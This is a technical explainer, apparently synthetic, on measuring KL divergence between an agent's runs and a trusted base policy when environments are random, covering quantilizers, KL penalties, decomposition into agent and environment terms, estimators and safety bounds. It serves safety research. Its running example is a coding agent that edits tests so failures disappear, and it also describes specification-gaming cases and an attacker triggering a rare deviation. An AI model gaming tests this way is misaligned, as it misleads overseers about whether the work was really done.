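# Measuring how far an agent's behaviour diverges from a base policy when the environment is random

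## What is being measured and why

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in steps, usually with a language model choosing each step. Researchers often want to measure how differently an agent behaves from a base policy, a second agent that they trust or at least understand better. They usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The calculation is routine for a model that answers one question and stops. But an agent's choices alternate with responses from tools, users and machines, and those responses can be random. Some of the difference between the records of two agents' runs may therefore come from that randomness rather than from the agents.

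### An agent run and its environment

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the settings in which developers train and test such agents, treat the environment as a random system with a hidden state. The hidden state might be the contents of a database, or what a user really wants. The agent never sees it directly. It sees observations, such as the output of a command, and it takes actions, such as a message or a call to a tool. The history is the sequence of everything visible so far. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, write it as

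hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation and each a is an action.

The policy, π(a | h), gives the probability of each next action a after a history h. The environment kernel, E(o | h, a), gives the probability of each response o after that history and action. Li and colleagues use two kernels, one for how the hidden state changes and one for what the agent sees of it, which combine into E when averaged over the hidden state. A full run, or trajectory, alternates draws from the policy and the environment kernel until the episode ends. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which deals with software-engineering agents, pads runs that stop early with empty actions and observations so that all runs are the same length.

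Making the model deterministic, so that it always emits its most probable next word, removes randomness from the policy but not from the environment. Abichandani and colleagues point out that a random tool output early in a run changes the history, and the same deterministic model then does something else.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. It reads some files, edits one, runs the project's test suite and reads the result. Some of the tests are flaky, which means they can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, argue that flakiness comes from how a test interacts with the program and the machine at run time, so reading the test's code often can't reveal it. They also cite an earlier project that ran whole test suites 10,000 times and still missed some flaky tests. *AgentAssay*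 (2026) cites research that puts flaky failures at 2–16% of all test failures in large software projects. Developers commonly rerun a failing test to see whether it passes. Practitioners at the software company SAP report using 500 hours of computing time a day on this for one product's main branch.

Noise also comes from outside the tests. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) list the container image, the network, the software dependencies and the limits on processor, memory and time among the factors that help determine whether an agent's patch passes. They regraded 1,929 archived patches from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agent. On the original host, 23 archived verdicts differed from all six reruns, and seven of those differences disappeared on a second host. Rebuilding the images changed 16 majority verdicts, or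 0.83%. These changes were few and didn't affect which agent scored best. But the patches were identical each time, so every changed verdict came from the environment.

### KL divergence in bits

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. If P is generating the outcomes, D(P‖Q) is the average amount of evidence each outcome gives that its source is P rather than Q.

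Suppose the coding agent has two options when a test fails. It can edit the code, or it can edit the test so that the failure goes away. The base policy edits the test 1 time in 100. The new agent does so half the time. Then

D(agent‖base) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

Swapping the two distributions changes the answer to 0.92 bits, because KL divergence depends on their order and so is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With the agent first, the sum grows large when the agent often does something that the base policy almost never does, which is the case a safety engineer cares about. With the base policy first, it grows large when the agent almost never does something that the base policy does often. If the agent takes an action to which the base policy gives zero probability, D(agent‖base) is infinite. This rarely happens with language models,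 since they normally give every allowed sequence of words at least a tiny probability.

A bit can also be understood as a halving. If half of the base distribution, by probability, is removed and the rest is scaled up to sum to one, every remaining outcome becomes twice as likely, and the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Keeping a quarter gives two bits, keeping one part in 1,024 gives ten, and keeping a fraction q gives log₂(1/q) bits.

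Converting a KL divergence back into a fraction of the base distribution can mislead, because KL divergence is an average and can be modest even when one rare action has become much more likely. By the halving rule, 2.33 bits corresponds to keeping about a fifth of the base distribution, which can make no outcome more than about five times as likely. But the agent above edits tests fifty times as often as the base policy.

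### Why stay near a base policy

Developers give an agent a reward to maximize or a specification to satisfy, and both are incomplete. A specification might forbid the agent from copying itself to other computers or sending messages outside approved channels, but it won't list the thousands of ordinary things that everybody assumes will stay the same. A test suite also checks only some of a program's requirements.

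Weak optimization of a flawed score often does little harm. Strong optimization searches more of the possible behaviours, and the score is wrong about some of the highest-scoring ones. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects examples from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to walk fast grew long legs and fell over. The same problem occurs with language models. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a revised prompt that raised the rate at which an AI judge approved a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt included vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system's precision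 at finding defects had not changed.

One response is to write a better reward, and another is to limit how far optimization can move the agent from a trusted policy. If the trusted policy almost never takes a disastrous action, an agent that stays close to it will seldom take one either, even though nobody specified which actions are disastrous. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* treats the base distribution as defining the domain in which the proxy score is still meaningful, and heavy optimization tends to leave that domain.

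The bound restricts the search, but whether the restricted region is safe depends on what the base policy does there. Wahi points out that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already near the base policy, while a large change can lead to a region where the score is accurate.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected score, then picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how likely the base policy was to take each one. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions the base policy might take.

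The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base distribution, so its divergence is log₂(1/q) bits, or 3.32 bits for q = 0.1. The divergence is an average, but the quantilizer also meets a stronger limit, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the base policy would pick some harmful exploit once in 1,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it at most once in 100, even if the exploit scores highest and a maximizer would pick it every time. It follows that relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs, on average, at most ten times what relying on the base distribution costs, which is the limit given in *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work.

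Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately wrong reward, such as paying a hopping robot for leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored well on the wrong reward but badly on the right one, and quantilizers beat it on the right one in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. These results are decent evidence that quantilizing is better than maximizing a bad reward, but thin evidence that it improves on copying the demonstrations.

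Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Problems could arise because changes in probability compound over many steps. An agent that quantilizes each of five successive decisions at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of five actions up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base policy. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* therefore applies quantilization to the choice of a whole multi-step policy.

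### KL penalties in language-model training

The second standard example is in much wider use. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty from the reward and maximize

average reward − β × D(trained model‖reference model),

where the reference model is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. Unlike a quantilizer, the penalty sets no hard limit. A big enough reward can pay for any finite divergence.

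*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of penalising divergence from a base policy through work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in 2017 and Daniel Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty in 2020 to train models to write summaries that people prefer. Long Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train models to follow instructions, work that led to ChatGPT. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a 2024 training method that has since become popular for agents, kept the penalty in its original form.

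Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The penalty slows training and doesn't always improve the result, and a reward that checks an answer against a fixed rule seems harder to exploit than a learned one. Ackermann and colleagues warn that leaving the penalty out is risky when the reward comes from another model. Their replacement steers training towards solutions where the reward changes gently, and it did better than a KL penalty in their experiments. KL divergence remains a useful measure of how far training has moved a model, even when it isn't penalized.

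Much of this work treats an episode as one prompt followed by one reply. Ackermann and colleagues do so explicitly. All the randomness after the prompt then comes from the model, so there is no need to account for the environment's contribution.

Another weakness, which no choice of β fixes, is that a bound on divergence can't guarantee that an agent is safer than its base policy. The base policy usually only imitates people whom the developers trust, and Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay close to the imitator without staying close to those people. Suppose a careful engineer never deletes the test suite, but a model trained on the engineer's work deletes it once in 1,000 runs because it can't rule the action out. An agent that uses this model as its base policy and copies it exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the engineer. Cohen and colleagues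 also prove that, after a sufficiently simple event that has never happened before, an agent can pursue nearly maximal reward with only a modest increase in its KL divergence from an idealized imitator.

### What a summary of a run can hide

People rarely look at whole runs. They look at a pass rate, a final answer or a bill. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, connects such summaries to the runs behind them: any summary of a run diverges no more than the run itself. If P and Q are distributions over runs, and f turns each run into a summary, then

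D(f(P)‖f(Q)) ≤ D(P‖Q).

The divergence between summaries of runs is at most the divergence between the full runs. A summary groups runs together and replaces their separate ratios P/Q with an average, so high and low ratios partly cancel. The inequality still holds if the summary is itself partly random, provided that the same procedure summarises both sets of runs.

This is why a bound on the divergence between whole runs is useful. It also applies to anything measured from those runs, including measurements nobody has thought of yet. A small divergence in one measurement, however, does not guarantee a small divergence between runs. For example, the agent described earlier edits the test half the time, against 1% for the base policy. If the suite passes 90% of the time after a code edit, because of flaky tests, and always after a test edit, the base policy passes in 90.1% of runs and the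 agent in 95%. The divergence between those pass rates is only about 0.02 bits, while the divergence between the runs is 2.33 bits, so someone who tracked only the pass rate could mistake the test editing for slightly better programming.

### Choice, luck and selection

An unusual result in a random environment can have more than one cause. Suppose the agent and the base policy always submit the same patch. The patch leaves a timing bug in place, so the test suite passes only one time in eight. When the suite does pass, the result is due to luck, because the agent and the base policy made the same choice.

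Now suppose an engineer restarts the whole run until the suite passes, and saves only the passing run. The chance of getting one within 20 attempts is 93%. Every saved run passes, compared with one in eight of the base policy's runs, so the saved runs diverge from the base policy's by log₂ 8, or 3 bits. All 3 bits come from the engineer's filter and none from the agent. Wahi advises holding the environment fixed when comparing ways of optimizing an agent, and reporting any change to it as part of the intervention, but here the filter left the test suite unchanged.

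A third agent might pass by editing the test, but a reader could catch that because the full log includes the edit. Telling luck from selection is harder, because a lucky agent could have produced the engineer's saved run, word for word, on its first attempt. The file doesn't include the seven or so failures that typically came before the saved run.

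## Splitting the divergence of a whole run into agent and environment terms

The engineer's filter created 3 bits of divergence between two agents that always made the same choice. We can trace where such bits come from by writing the probability of a whole run as a product of many factors. The logarithm in the KL divergence turns this product into a sum, and each term in the sum comes from the starting point, the agent or the environment.

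### The chain rule for runs

Suppose a run τ contains k actions. It starts with an observation o₀, such as the task description, and ends with oₖ, the response to the last action.

The measured agent has policy π, faces environment kernel E and gets its first observation from a distribution μ. The base policy is π₀, and its runs come from kernel E₀ and starting distribution μ₀. The probabilities of the same run under the two are

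P(τ) = μ(o₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × Πₜ E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Q(τ) = μ₀(o₀) × Πₜ π₀(aₜ | hₜ) × Πₜ E₀(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ),

where Π means a product and t runs from 0 to k − 1. Each factor depends only on what came earlier in the run, a pattern that information theorists call causal conditioning. Dividing P by Q and taking the logarithm gives

log₂ [P(τ)/Q(τ)] = log₂ [μ(o₀)/μ₀(o₀)] + Σₜ log₂ [π(aₜ | hₜ)/π₀(aₜ | hₜ)] + Σₜ log₂ [E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)/E₀(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)].

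The divergence D(P‖Q) is the average of this quantity over runs drawn from P. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each term can stand on its own. Take the one for action aₜ. It depends on nothing that happens after aₜ, so the rest of the run drops out of its average. Now hold the history hₜ fixed and average over the action, which the agent draws from π:

Σₐ π(a | hₜ) log₂ [π(a | hₜ)/π₀(a | hₜ)] = D(π(· | hₜ)‖π₀(· | hₜ)).

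This is the ordinary KL divergence between the two policies' next actions after that history. Only the average over histories remains. The same steps work for the environment's factors, with the history and the action both held fixed. Putting the pieces together,

D(P‖Q) = D(μ‖μ₀) + Σₜ avg[D(π(· | hₜ)‖π₀(· | hₜ))] + Σₜ avg[D(E(· | hₜ, aₜ)‖E₀(· | hₜ, aₜ))],

where avg is the average over the measured agent's runs in its own environment. The divergence between whole runs is the divergence at the start, plus the expected sum of the action terms, plus the expected sum of the environment terms. No term is negative, so a difference in the environment can't offset a difference in the agent's choices.

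Suppose the coding agent and the base policy submit the same patch and then run the test suite. The suite fails 40% of the time on the agent's machine and 10% of the time on the base policy's machine. After a failure, the agent edits the test 50% of the time and the base policy does so 1% of the time, as before. There are three possible kinds of run: the suite passes, the suite fails and the test is edited, or the suite fails and the test is not edited.

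| Run | Probability for the agent | Probability for the base policy | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite passes | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.35 |
| Suite fails, code edit | 0.2 | 0.099 | 0.20 |
| Suite fails, test edit | 0.2 | 0.001 | 1.53 |

The contributions add up to 1.38 bits. The chain rule gives the same total as the sum of two terms. The environment term, which compares a 40% failure rate with a 10% one, is 0.45 bits. The choice after a failure contributes 2.33 bits, and the agent has to make that choice in 40% of runs, so the action term is 0.93 bits.

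### When the environment terms cancel

If both agents face the same kernel and the same starting distribution, every ratio E/E₀ and μ/μ₀ equals 1, and its logarithm is zero. Only the action terms are left:

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ avg[D(π(· | hₜ)‖π₀(· | hₜ))].

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove this result for agents that hold conversations or call tools. In their proof, the environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of P/Q and cancel before averaging, so there is no need to know their values.

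But the environment still affects the divergence, which is an average over the histories that the measured agent encounters. The divergence is 0.93 bits if both agents run on the machine where the suite fails 40% of the time, and 0.23 bits if both run on the machine where it fails 10% of the time, although neither policy has changed. A divergence measured in a quiet test environment may therefore be too low for a noisier one, where the agent more often reaches situations where it differs from the base policy.

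The sum must also give every step equal weight. Reinforcement learning often discounts later steps, multiplying the weight by a factor γ below 1 at each step. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, point out that penalizing divergence at each step is equivalent to penalizing it over full runs when γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the 500th step would count less than 1% as much as the first, so divergence that late in the run would barely affect the penalty.

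Five conditions together are enough for the environment and starting terms to vanish and for the action terms to be computable from the log:

- Both agents face the same environment kernel. This fails if the base policy's runs date from before an update to a web service that both agents call.
- Both agents have the same starting distribution. This fails if the measured agent gets harder bugs to fix.
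- Both agents have the same action interface. This fails if only the measured agent has a command for deleting files, and the divergence is infinite if it ever uses the command.
- The recorded history is complete. This fails if the agent can run commands that the log omits.
- Nobody selects runs from outside. This fails if the harness throws away every run in which a tool call timed out.

The kernels need to match only on histories and actions that the measured agent can reach. The environment terms still cancel when there is a hidden state, if the log holds every action and observation. Given that log, knowing which agent acted gives no further information about the hidden state, so the next response has the same probabilities for both agents.

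An incomplete log can make an agent's choice look like a difference in the environment. Suppose the agent always clears the build cache before running the tests, and the base policy does so in one run in ten. The suite passes 90% of the time after a clear and 50% of the time otherwise. With a complete log, the action term is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the environment term is zero. If the log omits the command that clears the cache, the logged actions of the agent and the base policy are identical, but the agent's suite passes 90% of the time and the base policy's passes 54% of the time. The measured action term is then zero and the environment term is 0.44 bits, so an engineer would probably attribute the difference to the machine.

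Selection from outside is routine in training. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a training process for agent models that discards runs corrupted by interface failures, bad initializations or timeouts. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model called ROME, also filters out such runs and immediately starts a replacement from the same initial state. Filtering is sensible if the goal is to learn from clean examples, but it changes the distribution of runs. If each of 50 tool calls fails 1% of the time, only about 60% of runs survive the filter, and their distribution diverges from the unfiltered one by about 0.7 bits even though the agent is the same.

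### Tool outputs in language-model agents

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An action such as a command may take hundreds of tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. The chain rule therefore also applies within each action, so the action term becomes a sum over the tokens that the agent wrote.

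Tool outputs appear in the same text as the agent's tokens, but the agent didn't write them. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states the usual convention that observation tokens "enter the context but receive no probability". They influence everything the model writes next, but they contribute no factor to the policy's probability of the run. Training software implements this with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps the agent's tokens in the training loss and leaves out the rest.

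Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for the mask in *FlowSteer*. Their agent builds a workflow one edit at a time, and after each edit a program returns feedback that can be random. The log-probability of a run is a sum over the agent's tokens plus a sum over the feedback tokens. Training needs the gradient of this log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The environment sets the feedback probabilities, which don't depend on those parameters, so their gradient is zero and leaving them out doesn't change the total gradient. The masked gradient is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over runs equals the gradient of the expected reward.

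The argument is correct for the simple gradient they analyse, if the current policy generated the runs. The objective they train also clips large probability ratios and rescales rewards within each group of runs, which the proof doesn't cover. They also argue that the mask must reduce variance because it leaves fewer terms, but removing terms can increase variance when correlated terms offset each other. Even an unbiased gradient can be noisy. When a flaky test happens to pass, the reward goes up for every token in the run, including the tokens of a bad edit.

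In practice, the mask helped on all twelve benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. Training without it lowered the score from 81.25% to 67.97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but by only one problem out of 30 on the AIME 2025 exam.

A divergence calculation needs the same mask. If a program omits it and also sums the log-ratios of the two models over tool-output tokens, the extra amount measures, on average, how much better the trained model predicts the tool's output than the base model does. This is not an environment term, because it compares two models' predictions of text that neither of them produced. If training has improved those predictions by 0.01 bits per token, a 2,000-token test log adds 20 bits to the total, even if the agent's choices haven't changed. If the predictions have become worse, the total is too low.

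### Estimating the action terms from logged runs

Nobody can list every possible run, so researchers estimate the action terms from a sample of the measured agent's runs. They can use either of two methods, both correct on average. The first needs less computation, because it uses only two probabilities for each token the agent wrote, one under the agent and one under the base policy. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the base policy's, adds these logarithms up over each run, and averages the totals over runs. The second needs more computation, because it compares the two models' complete next-token distributions at each point where the agent wrote a token. This gives the exact KL divergence for each step, which the method adds up over each run and averages over runs.

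In the coding example, suppose that both agents use the machine where the suite fails 40% of the time and that each edit is a single token. Summed log-ratios give a run 0 bits if the suite passes, 5.64 bits if the agent edits the test and −0.99 bits if it edits the code. The exact method gives 0 bits if the suite passes and 2.33 bits if it fails, whatever the agent then does. Both methods average 0.93 bits, but the standard deviation is 2.39 bits for summed log-ratios and 1.14 bits for the exact method. With 100 runs, the standard errors are 0.24 and 0.11 bits.

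All the noise left in the exact method comes from the environment. If the suite always failed, every run would give exactly 2.33 bits. Summed log-ratios also contain noise from the agent's random choices. Comparing complete distributions removes that noise, but the researcher can only learn how often the suite fails by doing more runs.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) recommends the exact method and presents a theorem that its variance is never higher. This is always true of a single step, but over a whole run the variance can be higher, because a low log-ratio at one step can go with a high divergence at the next. Suppose the agent starts with A or B equally often, and the base policy starts with A 80% of the time. After A, the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes 25% of the time, and after B the two behave identically.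 The summed log-ratios come to 1.32 bits on every run, while the exact method gives 2.32 bits on half the runs and 0.32 bits on the rest. Such neat offsetting is probably rare in real logs, and the exact method is still the better default when the complete distributions are available.

When they aren't, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a formula that needs only the sampled token's probability under each policy. Each token contributes ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the base policy's probability divided by the agent's. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. The average is the same as before, but no token can contribute a negative amount. In the coding example, a test edit contributes 4.23 bits and a code edit 0.43 bits, so the estimates are less spread out.

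### Growth with the length of a run

Because the terms add up and none is negative, small differences accumulate. An agent that diverges from its base policy by an average of 0.001 bits per token would look almost identical to it on any single token, but over 50,000 action tokens the total is 50 bits. By the halving rule, keeping only about one part in 10¹⁵ of the base distribution produces the same divergence. The 50,000 tokens don't include tool outputs, so the full transcript could be much longer.

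Li, Liu and colleagues derive the matching upper limit on the total, which is the number of tokens times the largest divergence at any one token. But a small total doesn't rule out a large divergence somewhere in the run. Suppose the network drops out in one run in 1,000, and the agent then diverges from the base policy by 10 bits in one step. That step adds only 0.01 bits to the average over runs, and a few hundred test runs might not include a dropout.

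The average per token can also hide which turns the divergence comes from. Su and colleagues ran a model with an instruction that helped it solve a task, then compared the probability of each action with and without the instruction. In 78% of successful runs on tasks that the base model couldn't solve, exactly one turn accounted for at least a fifth of the total absolute log-ratio, and no run had more than three such turns. In one run, the important turn was a call to a function that the model never found without help. Keeping only successful runs may exaggerate the pattern, but the result suggests looking at the largest terms as well as the sum.

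Length causes a worse problem when researchers reuse one policy's runs to study another. The standard method, importance sampling, weights each run by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that during training the ratios for single tokens stayed fairly stable while the ratio for all the preceding text drifted away from 1. The paper also shows that the variance of this ratio grows exponentially with length if the log-ratios of single tokens are independent and normally distributed. Under that assumption, a divergence of 0.001 bits per token over 50,000 tokens gives the ratio a variance of about 10³⁰, while its logarithm has a mean of 50 bits and a standard deviation of only about 12 bits. Researchers can therefore use the agent's own logs to measure the divergence of a long run, but they can't realistically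 reweight the base policy's logs to stand in for them.

Su and colleagues found that one or two turns dominated, which fits poorly with the bell-curve assumption, so the exact figures are only a guide. Cai and colleagues also study single replies without tools. Their ratio carries over to agents if both policies face the same kernel and the log is complete, because the environment's factors cancel in that case too.

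### When the scored policy is not the one that generated the run

The estimates so far assume that the agent's probabilities come from the policy that generated the run, but often they don't. Developers typically generate runs with a program built for speed and train the model with a different one that computes gradients accurately. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the same model with the same input can give different token probabilities in the two programs. The average gap is small, but for a few tokens it can reach 1.0, the largest possible.

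Li, Liu and colleagues describe several reasons why a token's probability can differ between generation and training. The programs used for each add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. Some models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and a small rounding difference can change which ones are used. In their example, a token has probability 0.9 when the model generates it and 0.001 when the trainer scores it. The trainer may also have updated the model since it generated the run. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its own training. A token with probability above 0.4 at generation could score as low as 0.01, while the other tokens in the same sequence differed by only about 0.001 on average. One or a few such tokens often preceded a collapse in the quality of the whole sequence.

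The effect on a measured divergence is easy to work out. Call the policy that generated the run g and the version that the trainer scores s. Averaging log₂(s/π₀) over tokens drawn from g gives

D(g‖π₀) − D(g‖s).

The calculation subtracts the mismatch from the true divergence, so on average it underestimates how far the agent diverged from the base policy. The token whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.001 lowers its run's total by 9.8 bits. Saving the probabilities when each token is generated, and using them in place of s, removes the error.

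Agents add further sources of mismatch because the harness handles the text between turns. *T1* (2026), on training agents that work in a computer terminal, describes a harness that stores each message as parsed text and rebuilds the whole history from a template before every turn. The discrepancies accumulate over a run, which can contain about 10,000 scored positions. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a system for training models, rebuilding the text can split it into different tokens, delete earlier reasoning or rewrite tool calls. In both projects, the trainer reuses the exact tokens the model generated.

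A harness may also shorten a long history before showing it to the model. *RTPO* (2026) considers the case where the trainer then scores the actions against the full history. The two probabilities in each ratio are then based on different contexts, which biases training, and the bias worsens in later turns as more history is omitted. Sampling settings can also cause a mismatch. Many systems use top-p sampling, which never emits the least likely tokens, although the full distribution gives them some probability. *AgentOmnia* disables this cut-off during generation so that the model and the trainer have the same set of possible tokens.

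Correcting a mismatch afterwards is harder. A common correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its scored and generated probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects the next-token probabilities given the earlier text, but not how often that earlier text appears in the sample. *Let It Flow* leaves out tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues object that leaving tokens out of the loss doesn't bring the two policies closer. They drop the entire sequence if any token diverges too far, and in their experiments on mathematics problems this kept training stable where ordinary clipping did not.

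Their method is more likely to drop long runs, because they contain more tokens that might cross the threshold. If each token has a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing so, the method keeps only 37% of runs with 50,000 action tokens. Dropping the others is another form of selection from outside.

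## What a bound on the agent's own choices guarantees

If the conditions for cancellation hold, only the action terms remain. Let B be their total in bits. The guarantee a small B provides depends on how often the base policy would do what the developer fears, and on whether B limits the average across runs or the total in every run.

### The limit on a single event

Take any event that the full record of a run would settle, such as the deletion of a production database. The base policy causes it with probability p and the agent with probability q. Noting only whether the event happened is a way of summarizing a run, so by the data-processing inequality

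kl(q‖p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ B.

Here kl(q‖p) is the KL divergence between two distributions over a yes-or-no outcome, where "yes" has probability q in the first and p in the second. It grows as q rises above p, so each value of B sets a maximum value of q.

Let p be one in a million and B be 5 bits. At q = 0.29, the first term of the formula is 0.29 × log₂ 290,000, or 5.26 bits, and the second is −0.35 bits, for a total of 4.91 bits. At q = 0.30, the total is 5.10 bits, which exceeds the bound. The limit on q is therefore slightly above 0.29, so an agent that stays within 5 bits could still make a one-in-a-million accident happen in nearly three runs out of ten.

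A simpler formula gives almost the same answer. The divergence kl(q‖p) is at least q log₂(1/p) − 1, so q is at most (B + 1)/log₂(1/p), which is 0.30 here. This limit depends on the event's rarity only through the logarithm of p. The first three columns of limits below are for a bound on the average, and the last is for a bound on every run.

| Base policy's probability | Average of 1 bit | Average of 5 bits | Average of 10 bits | At most 5 bits on every run |
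|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.032 |
| 1 in a million | 0.068 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.000032 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.042 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.000000032 |

Reducing the event's probability under the base policy from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the 5-bit limit by only about a third. But if the base policy never causes the event, an agent with a finite divergence never does either.

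An agent can reach these limits when the event is a single action. If it takes that action with probability q and otherwise copies the base policy, its divergence is exactly kl(q‖p). If the event also depends on random outcomes in the environment, the agent usually can't reach the limits, because it controls only its own actions.

The same inequality limits how often an agent can skip something useful. If the base policy runs a safety check in 99% of runs, an agent within 5 bits of that policy might run the check in only about 15%.

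### A cap on every run

Limiting the log-ratio on every run, instead of its average, gives a much stronger guarantee. If no run is more than 2ᴮ times as likely under the agent as under the base policy, then adding up the runs in which the event happens gives q ≤ 2ᴮ × p. With B = 5, an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy has at most a 32-in-a-million chance under the agent. To get the same limit from a bound on the average, a developer would have to keep the divergence of the whole run to about 0.0001 bits.

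Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove both kinds of limit for a model that might reproduce a copyrighted work. Their base is a model that never had access to the work. For the limit on the average, they also assume that a run's log-ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average B, except with probability δ. Then q is at most 2^((1+ε)B) × p + δ. The agent in the 5-bit example doesn't meet this assumption. Its log-ratio is about 18 bits in the 29% of runs where it causes the accident and −0.5 bits in the rest, so no run is close to the average of 5.

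A quantilizer that chooses among whole policies meets a cap on every run by design. For other agents, somebody has to pick the cap. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user state a tolerable rate of violations, then uses data from the safe policy to find a cap that keeps the expected rate below it. At deployment, the system draws proposals and rejects some of them so that the ratio stays within the cap. In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate cap improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The method suits tolerances like 1% better than one in a million, which would probably take on the order of a million runs of safe data.

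### Average and worst-case observations

As with the network dropout, the average over runs can be small even when the agent deviates a lot after a rare observation. If an agent deviates by 20 bits only after it sees a certain web page, which happens in one run in 1,000, the average is 0.02 bits and the maximum is 20 bits. A 20-bit deviation is enough for the agent to always take an action that the base policy would take one time in a million.

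An attacker who can put the page in front of the agent can then trigger the action every time.

Cohen and colleagues therefore average the log-ratio over the agent's actions given a fixed sequence of observations, and take the largest such average over all sequences. The environment's probabilities don't appear in the definition.

Taking the maximum over observation sequences fixed in advance can underestimate the divergence when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose the agent and the base policy both start with A or B equally often. The environment responds to A with x and to B with y. The agent deviates by 20 bits after A and x or B and y, but not after A and y or B and x. Every real run then includes a 20-bit deviation. But if the observation is always x, or always y, only half the runs include one, so the maximum over fixed sequences is 10 bits. Letting the worst-case observation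 depend on the actions so far raises the maximum to 20 bits.

Both maximums are hard to measure because nobody can test every possible observation, and a search for bad ones gives only a lower bound. Logged runs do give a fair estimate of the average.

### When the base policy is an imitator

All of these limits are relative to p, which for an imitator is the model's probability and not that of the people it imitates. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns how large it can be in a new situation. It has four premises:

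- The base policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every policy that a computer program could follow, gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and updates these weights on actions that trusted people took.
- A program can compute the agent's utility, such as its total reward. This program can be very short.
- An event E has just happened for the first time in the history, and a program can recognize it.
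- The agent aims for an expected utility of v, which can be any amount below the best achievable.

It follows that some policy achieves more than v from then on, while diverging from the imitator by less than

d + ℓ(U) + ℓ(E) + ℓ(s) bits.

Here ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility U, recognizes E, or computes the number s. The number s is v times the imitator's probability for the history so far. The constant d covers a little extra code, such as a search procedure.

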